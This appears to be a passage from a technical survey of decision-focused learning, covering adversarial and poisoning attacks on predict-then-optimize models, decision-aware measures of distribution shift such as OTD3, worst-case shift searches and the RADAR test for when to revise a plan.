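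All these figures come from a search that takes small steps along the gradient and may miss the worst attack, so Xu, Wang and Teng also computed the worst attack exactly for 15 cases. They rewrote the neural network and the scheduling problem as one set of linear constraints with yes-or-no variables, which record whether each neuron is on and whether each limit of the grid is binding. A solver can then find the input that leads to the highest cost. These attacks did more damage than those found in 30 gradient steps. Farhat's attack takes only one step, so its results probably understate the damage a determined attacker could do, even when the surrogate gradient is good.

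A robust solver is another possible defense, though the evidence for it comes from random errors rather than attacks. Caunhye and colleagues randomly changed each feature by between −100% and +500% of its value. Average regret was 32.5 for SPO+ and 10.3 for their version with a robust solver. Using pessimistic cost predictions with an ordinary solver gave higher regret than SPO+ with no defense, mostly between 38 and 85. The features in this simulation are uninformative, so the test doesn't show how well the robust solver would handle an attacker who corrupts useful ones.

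### Poisoned training data

Kinsey and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making*, studied an attacker who slightly alters the features of every training record to spoil a particular later decision. If $x_0$ and $c_0$ are the features and true values of the target case, and $f$ measures the quality of the decision, the attacker solves

$$\min_{e}\ f\left(z^*(m_{w^*}(x_0)),\, c_0\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w \sum_i \ell\left(m_w(x_i + e_i),\, c_i\right),\ \ l_i \le e_i \le u_i ,$$

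where $m_w$ is the model, $\ell$ is its training loss and $e_i$ is the change to record $i$. The problem is hard because the effect of any change is known only after the model has been trained on it. Kinsey (2024), in *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis, explains how the search works. It tracks how each step of training responds to the altered records, and follows these responses through to the final decision.

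An attack on an accuracy-trained model involves the solver only once, at the end. In decision-focused learning, every training step contains a derivative of the solver's answer, so the attacker needs the derivative of that derivative. This takes far more computation, and numerical errors build up.

| Problem | Attack designed for accuracy training | Attack designed for DFL |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial quadratic problems with 250 or 750 training records | Effective, and also harmed DFL | Sometimes effective, but unreliable |
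| Portfolios of 50 stocks, with altered historical prices | Often harmed DFL too, but inconsistently | More harmful on average than the attack on accuracy training |
| Matching scientific papers by predicted citations | Effective, and also harmed DFL | More harmful than the attack on accuracy training |

Direct attacks thus hurt DFL more on two of the three problems. Kinsey attributes most of this to DFL's better performance before the attack. Before the attack, DFL scored between −0.094 and −0.005 on the portfolios, and accuracy training scored between −0.65 and −0.32 (higher is better). On the matching problem, DFL scored 2.65 to 4.59 and accuracy training scored 2.37 to 2.90. Because DFL started higher, we can't tell from its larger fall which model made better decisions after the attack.

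The direct attacks on DFL also often did less harm when the attacker was allowed to make larger changes. This can't happen with the best possible attack, because an attacker allowed larger changes could still make smaller ones. The search must have missed much better attacks, so the measured harm is only a lower bound on what poisoning could do.

Attacking DFL directly is hard, but an attacker with access to the training data can instead train an ordinary accuracy-based model, design poison for it, and expect that poison to work on the decision-focused model too. Poison doesn't carry over from every kind of model. Kinsey also attacked a network that goes straight from features to decisions, using a technique that works well on image classifiers. The attack barely harmed that network, and its effect on the other two models followed no clear pattern.

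### A few large lies or many small ones

Kinsey and colleagues note that the attacker's problem can also include falsified costs. In that case, the more vulnerable approach depends on what kind of falsification the attacker can get away with. Suppose the company has ten records without features, and route A always takes 10 minutes and route B 12:

| Falsification | Average for A | Average for B | Days on which A is faster | Accuracy training picks | SPO+ picks |
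|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 10 of 10 | A | A |
| One time for A raised to 60 | 15 | 12 | 9 of 10 | B | A |
| Six times for B lowered to 9.9 | 10 | 10.74 | 4 of 10 | A | B |

Falsifying one travel time by 50 minutes makes accuracy training choose the wrong route, because it follows the averages. It doesn't affect the choice made by SPO+, which in this example picks the route that is faster on more days. Six small falsifications totaling 12.6 minutes make only SPO+ choose the wrong route. A simple check for implausible travel times would catch the large change and miss the small ones, so it would protect accuracy training better than SPO+.

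Hand-checked trips can help against slightly falsified records, as in the reweighting method of Zhang and colleagues. They prove that records shifted toward a wrong decision tend to get lower scores, but the proof assumes that the attacker picks records at random and chooses the direction of each shift without regard to the checked trips or the trained model.

A real attacker would be more selective. In Zhang and colleagues' geometry, the size of the smallest change to a record that creates a tie with a neighboring decision is the reduced cost divided by the length of $\delta$. With times of 10 minutes for A and 12 for B, that is $2/\sqrt2$, or about 1.4, and the change raises A by one minute and lowers B by one. An attacker can use this formula to find the records whose decisions are easiest to flip. An attacker who also knows which trips the company will check can alter records for conditions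 that none of those trips cover. The company should choose the trips at random, across all the conditions it plans for, and keep the choice secret.

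## Can the cost of a shift be estimated before it is felt?

A delivery company would rather know that a change matters before its vans run late. Researchers have proposed distances between data sets that take decisions into account, a lower limit on the loss from keeping old decisions, a search for the most harmful shift, and a test that signals when a plan needs revising. These methods can separate many harmful changes from harmless ones. But all except the search need data from the new conditions, and none of the studies shows whether models trained with DFL or models trained for accuracy lose more from a shift.

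### Why ordinary distances mislead

Suppose two routes take 5 and 7 minutes, and then both times double. In another pair, the routes take 5 and 5.1 minutes, and only the 5-minute route slows slightly.

| Old times | New times | Distance moved | Loss from keeping the old route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | 10 and 14 | 8.6 | 0 |
| 5 and 5.1 | 5.2 and 5.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first change is 43 times as large, but only the second changes the best route. The Wasserstein distance gives the same two figures as the table. Total variation and KL divergence, which compare the probability of each outcome before and after a change, don't distinguish the two changes. If the old and new times are certain, total variation is 1, its maximum, and KL divergence is infinite in both cases.

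*Decision-Focused Optimal Transport*, which Liu wrote with Suhan Liu, shows that a small change in the true costs can cause only a limited loss, while a large change may or may not matter. If a decision was the best one under the old costs, keeping it loses at most the distance the costs have moved, multiplied by the largest distance between two permitted decisions. For a choice between two routes, that factor is $\sqrt2$, so the second change could have caused a loss of at most 0.28 minutes. The first could have caused a loss of up to 12 minutes but caused none. A small change in the features does not limit the loss in this way, because it can make a predictor switch to a much worse route.

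Even shifts of the same size can cause different losses. Liu and Liu describe a retailer with three types of customer, for whom the best orders are 9, 10 and 11 units. In one shift, a sixth of all customers change from the second type to the first, and in another, a sixth change from the second type to the third. Both shifts have the same total variation and KL divergence, but the least possible loss from keeping the old orders is 0.08 in the first shift and 0.29 in the second.

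Before any new data arrive, a company can also check its own records for how close two routes are to a tie. As in Zhang and colleagues' geometry, the smallest change that creates a tie is the difference between the two routes' times divided by $\sqrt2$. This margin is 1.41 for times of 5 and 7 minutes and 0.07 for times of 5 and 5.1 minutes. Liu uses the margin to decide where more data would help, but it also limits future losses.

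If no route's time will change by more than 1 minute, the best route can stop being the best only on days when it led by less than 2 minutes. On such a day, staying with it adds at most 2 minutes minus the lead. Suppose a tenth of all days have leads that small, and those leads average 1 minute. Staying with the routes that were best before the shift then adds at most 0.1 minutes per trip on average. This estimate requires a guess about the size of the change but not its direction.

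### Adding decisions to the distance

Rodriguez-Diaz, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?*, propose a distance called OTD3. It builds on optimal transport, which pairs the cases of one data set with those of another, splitting cases where necessary, and charges a cost for each pair. The distance is the lowest total cost over all ways of pairing:

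$$d(D, D') = \min_{\pi}\ \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, C_{ij},$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of the data that pairs case $i$ with case $j$. Earlier distances of this kind base the cost $C_{ij}$ on features and labels. OTD3 adds a third term:

$$C = \alpha_X\, d(x, x') + \alpha_Y\, d(c, c') + \alpha_W\, \left| g(z; c') - g(z'; c') \right| .$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the best decisions for the true costs $c$ and $c'$, $g$ is the value of a decision, and the user sets the weights $\alpha$. The third term is the loss from using the first case's decision in the second case.

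For the two changes in the table above, the decision term is correctly 0 for the harmless change and 0.1 for the other. But the label terms are still 8.6 and 0.2, so the harmless change counts as larger unless the decision term has more than 84 times the weight of the label term.

OTD3 is not a metric, although Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues call it one, because their formula can give a different distance in each direction. If the times of two routes change from (5, 7) to (20, 10) minutes, a driver who keeps the old route loses 10 minutes. If the times then change back, a driver who keeps the newer route loses only 2. This asymmetry is useful for predicting damage, since the first change does more harm than the second.

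The paper's main example uses the resource problem from Johnson-Yu and colleagues' drift tests, in which a straight line is fitted to data. The target data are values of $10(x^3 - 0.65x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Source A replaces 0.65 with 0, and source B replaces it with 1.2. The line slopes upward when trained on A and downward when trained on B, and only the upward slope suits the target data.

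Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues report a regret of zero for the model from A and close to 4 for the model from B, but the same distance based on features and labels for both sources. The distances can't be equal in general, because which source looks closer depends on how resources are paired. Pairing resources with equal features gives values that differ from the target by $6.5|x|$ for A and $5.5|x|$ for B, or 3.25 and 2.75 on average, so A looks farther away. Pairing them by value alone gives average differences of about 1.6 for A and 2.1 for B, so A looks closer.

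If distance is measured by plain differences, the two distances are equal only at a particular balance between features and labels, which the paper doesn't give. This makes the example stronger in one respect, because when features have a large weight, the ordinary distance is smaller for the wrong source rather than equal for both.

### How well the distance predicted transfer

Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues tested OTD3 on this resource problem, on inventory orders, and on shortest paths across Warcraft maps. For the first two, they applied models trained on each source directly to the target data. For the maps, they trained a model on one of 30 sources, each with 1,000 maps and its own travel costs for the types of terrain, and then trained it further on up to 100 target maps. The map test therefore measures how useful a source is as a starting point, which is related to the harm from a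 shift but is a different quantity.

Including decisions in the distance made it a much better predictor of regret on the resource and map tasks. Including them made little difference on the inventory task, where cases with different demand also need different orders, so the labels already contain most of the information that decisions would add.

On the maps, the best weights were 0.75 for features, 0.25 for decisions and nothing for labels. With tuned weights, the distance soon explained more than 60% of the variation in how much each source helped. But the researchers chose those weights to maximize the same correlation they report, so this figure is too high. The comparison with fixed weights is more convincing. In that comparison, OTD3 also beat the ordinary distance once it had at least 30 target maps. OTD3 worked poorly with the largest of five neural networks, whose regret varied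 erratically.

Another test kept the shifts the same but changed the objective. The shifts did less harm when the objective was to minimize both the path's cost and its length than when it was to minimize cost alone. OTD3 reflected this difference, which a distance based only on features and labels can't do because it is the same for both objectives.

The paper also gives an upper bound on the regret $R_T(f)$ of a predictor $f$ in the target data:

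$$R_T(f) \le R_S(\tilde f) + R_T(\tilde f) + k_1 L\,\phi(\lambda) + \frac{1}{\alpha_W}\, d\left(D_T^f, D_S\right).$$

The first two terms are the regret of a reference predictor $\tilde f$ on the source and target data, so the bound is useful only if a single predictor can do well on both. The third term accounts for paired cases with similar features but very different reference predictions. The last term is the OTD3 distance between the source and target data, with the target decisions taken from $f$.

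Like Li and colleagues' bounds for robust training, this bound doesn't cover problems in which decision quality can jump, such as choosing a route or the best resource. Computing its last term also requires the true costs of the target cases, and anyone who has them can measure the regret of $f$ directly. OTD3 is more useful for comparing many possible sources without training a model on each.

### The least that old decisions must cost

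Liu and Liu need no weights, because they use regret itself as the transport cost. Suppose a company has given each of 100 regular customers the best route for that customer. Later it measures a new set of travel times but doesn't know which customer each belongs to. If $\mu$ is the distribution of the old costs and $\nu$ that of the new ones, their decision-focused divergence is

$$W(\mu, \nu) = \min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\left[\, y^\top z^*(x) - y^\top z^*(y) \,\right],$$

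where $\gamma$ is any way of pairing old costs $x$ with new costs $y$. However the individual customers changed, keeping their old routes loses at least this much on average.

In a hypothetical example, 60 customers have the highway as their route and 40 have the ring road. In the new data, the highway is 2 minutes faster for 50 customers, and the ring road is 1 minute faster for 20 and 6 minutes faster for 30.

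| Assumption about who changed | Average loss (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Most favorable | 0.1 |
| Old and new times unrelated | 1.6 |
| Least favorable | 2.8 |

At least ten highway customers must now be on the wrong route, because only 50 still need the highway. At best, those ten lose 1 minute each, which gives the divergence of 0.1.

This calculation uses the old data only to count how many customers have each route. How much faster the highway used to be doesn't matter, because the loss depends on the customer's route and the new times. The same is true of any linear problem, so one can group the old cases by decision before pairing them with the new ones. With 512 cases in each population and four decisions in use, grouping cut a test problem from 262,144 variables to 2,048 and the median solving time from 2.4 seconds to 0.008 seconds.

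Grouping also makes the divergence easier to estimate from samples. With $n$ cases from each population, the error is at most of the order

$$B\sqrt{K/n},$$

where $K$ is the number of different decisions in use and $B$ is the largest possible regret. Four times as much data therefore halves this bound, whatever the number of costs. For the squared Wasserstein distance, the general bound shrinks like $n^{-2/d}$ with $d$ costs. For the 40 streets of a 5×5 grid, halving it takes about a million times as much data. The advantage is smaller when many decisions are in use. A 5×5 grid has only 70 direct routes between opposite corners, but a 10×10 grid has 48,620.

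A high divergence is a good reason to revise the decisions, but they may also need revising when the divergence is low. Suppose two routes have 50 customers each, and every customer now needs the other route. Half the customers still need each route, so the divergence is zero even though every customer is on the wrong one.

The same calculation can apply to a predictor, since the old costs in the formula affect only the decisions. Replacing them with the predicted costs makes the divergence a lower bound on the predictor's average regret under the new conditions. Computing this bound requires only the mix of decisions the predictor makes and a sample of the new true costs.

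### Following patients over time

Liu and Liu compared these estimates with losses calculated for real patients using an invented objective. Their data come from 42 people with Parkinson's disease, whose symptoms and voices researchers recorded over six months. A care plan divides ten hours a week between exercise, nursing, rest and speech therapy, and its value depends on the patient's age, symptom scores and voice. Each patient receives the best of four plans on day 50 and keeps it. The table gives the average regret at two later dates.

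| Estimate | Day 100 | Day 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Following each patient | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Decision-focused divergence | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Divergence adjusted for how many patients keep the same best plan | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Pairing the most similar patients (Wasserstein) | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| Treating old and new conditions as unrelated | 0.496 | 0.463 |

Treating the old and new conditions as unrelated overestimated the loss about 30-fold on day 100 and 13-fold on day 150, because patients mostly resemble their earlier selves. The divergence, which cannot exceed the true loss, barely rose between the two dates while the true loss doubled.

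The adjusted version mixes in randomness until the share of patients whose best plan is unchanged matches the real share. It came closest both times, but it still underestimated the loss on day 150 by 42%. It also relied on knowing the real share, which came from following the same patients and isn't available to someone with only two separate samples. In practice, the company would have to take that share from an earlier period and hope it still applied.

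Better estimates did not always lead to better decisions about when to reassess the patients. In a further test, each rule triggered reassessment of a group once the group's estimated regret passed a tolerance. When the cost of reassessment was low, always reassessing on the earlier of two dates had a lower total cost than any rule based on estimates. When it was high, never reassessing had the lowest total cost. Even a rule that used the patients' true regret did worse than these fixed schedules. Inaccurate estimates were therefore not the only problem. The tolerance was the same in both cases, when it should depend on the cost of reassessment.

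### Searching for the most harmful shift

If a company has no data from the new conditions, it can search its old data for the mix of cases that would harm its decisions most. Ren and colleagues do this for decisions that allocate scarce resources, where the right choice for one person depends on who else needs help. Their emergency-room example shows that average accuracy can fall while decisions become easier. We can calculate the difference in a smaller, invented case.

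A clinic has one treatment for every two patients. The model predicts a 90% chance that patients of type X need it, but they never do. It predicts an 80% chance for patients of type Y, who always need it. The treatment therefore goes to the type X patient whenever one patient of each type arrives.

| Share of type X | Patients misclassified | Pairs in which the wrong patient gets the treatment |
|---|---|---|
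| 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Accuracy falls most when every patient at the clinic is type X, but the allocation then does no harm because nobody needs the treatment. The allocation does the most harm when the two types are evenly mixed. A search that scores each patient separately can't find this mix, because the allocation does harm only when both types are present.

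Ren and colleagues therefore search over whole groups. They start with equal weights on the people in each group, use those weights to draw many new groups, and measure how much worse the model's allocation is than the best one. They then move weight toward the people whose presence raises this loss, within a limit set by the user. After doing this for every group, they give more weight to the groups with the highest losses. Like a φ-divergence ambiguity set, this search only reweights cases already in the data.

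The experiments use US census data, with each state as a group. The models predict employment or income, and the decision maker gives limited help to the people who seem to need it most. In one test of income predictions, the shift that most increased misclassification caused 14% as much allocation loss as the shift that was worst for allocation. Someone who tested the model only for accuracy would have underestimated the worst-case allocation loss about sevenfold.

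The worst shift also depended on the details of the decision, and could change if the limit was a budget in which people cost different amounts rather than a fixed number of places. A company therefore has to repeat the search for each problem it plans to solve.

The search is approximate and is guaranteed to reach at least about 37% of the highest possible loss. It did much better in tests against a standard solver with groups of eight people. In 87% of these comparisons, it reached more than 80% of the loss the solver found, and it always reached more than 60%.

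Ren and colleagues ran the search on models trained with SPO+ and on models trained for accuracy, and accuracy was a poor guide to the worst shift for both. Their charts divide each loss by the worst loss for the same kind of model, so they don't show which kind of training leads to higher losses under its worst shift, although the experiment was well suited to answering that question.

### When to revise a plan

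Once the search has shown what could go wrong, a monitor can check whether it has. Reacting to every change wastes effort. In an experiment in *What Changed?* (2026), which judged models by accuracy, retraining after a harmless shift used 2,000 labeled cases and raised accuracy by only 0.002.

Tracking the current route's travel time isn't enough either. If snow slows every route equally, trips take longer but the old route is still the best. The old route can also stop being the best without any change in its travel time, for example if the ring road becomes much faster.

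The test in *Deciding When to Decide*, called RADAR, instead monitors how much the current plan $z_0$ loses compared with the best plan for current conditions:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[f(z_0; X)\right] - \min_z \mathbb{E}\left[f(z; X)\right],$$

where $f$ is the cost of a plan and $X$ describes the conditions. It signals if there is strong evidence that $\Delta$ exceeds a tolerance $\tau$. The steps are:

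1. If the planner's priorities are unknown, infer them from the old plan by finding the priorities that would make it the best one for the old data.
2. Split the recent data at random into two halves, and use the first half to find the best new plan.
3. On the second half, compute the average extra cost of the old plan over the new one, $\hat\Delta$, and the standard deviation of this difference, $\hat\sigma$.
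4. With $m$ cases in the second half, signal if
$$\frac{\sqrt{m}\,(\hat\Delta - \tau)}{\hat\sigma} > q .$$

Using separate halves matters because a new plan tends to look too good on the data that produced it. For a single test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, $q$ is 1.645. Suppose that over 100 days the old route takes an average of 1.5 minutes longer than the new one, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the tolerance is 0.5 minutes. The statistic is $10 \times 1/5 = 2$, which is above $q$, so the test raises an alarm.

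Repeated checks need a higher threshold, because each one is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 planned checks, $q$ rises to 2.81, and the same difference would trigger an alarm only with at least 197 days in the second half. If the monitor uses the latest 200 days and checks every 10 days, it may take up to 208 days to raise an alarm after an abrupt change well beyond the tolerance, and by then the company has already incurred much of the cost of the shift.

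In one experiment, the plan divided shelf space among clothing, footwear and accessories, and images of products represented demand. A harmless shift changed which clothes customers wanted but not how much they wanted from each group. A harmful shift changed the best division of space but hardly affected the cost of the old division. The table shows how often each test signaled at the largest shift, over 50 repetitions.

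| Test | Harmless shift | Harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 6% | 68% |
| Any change in the data | 100% | 66% |
| Change in the average of the data | 100% | 14% |
| Change in the cost of the current plan | 6% | 4% |

RADAR was the only test that usually detected the harmful shift without flagging the harmless one. But it still missed the harmful shift about a third of the time, so the plan may no longer be good even when RADAR detects nothing.

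The researchers also applied RADAR to Atlanta's police zones, which the city drew in 2011 and replaced in March 2019. When they ran the monitor on past records, it first signaled in June 2016, while a standard test for changes in the data signaled at every check. The new zones cut the workload imbalance by 43%, so a much better plan existed by 2019. But nobody knows exactly when the old zones became inadequate, so this case can't show how promptly the monitor signaled.

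The result also depends on the assumed form of the planner's objective. If several sets of priorities explain the old plan equally well, some may imply a loss above the tolerance and others a loss below it. More data on current conditions can't show which set is right, so the company has to ask the planner what matters more.

RADAR tests a single fixed plan, whereas a predict-then-optimize pipeline makes a new decision for every case. A company could adapt RADAR by retraining its predictor on half of the recent records and comparing the costs of the old and retrained predictors' decisions on the other half. That comparison would show whether retraining is worthwhile, which the old predictor's regret alone would not, because some of that regret may be unavoidable.
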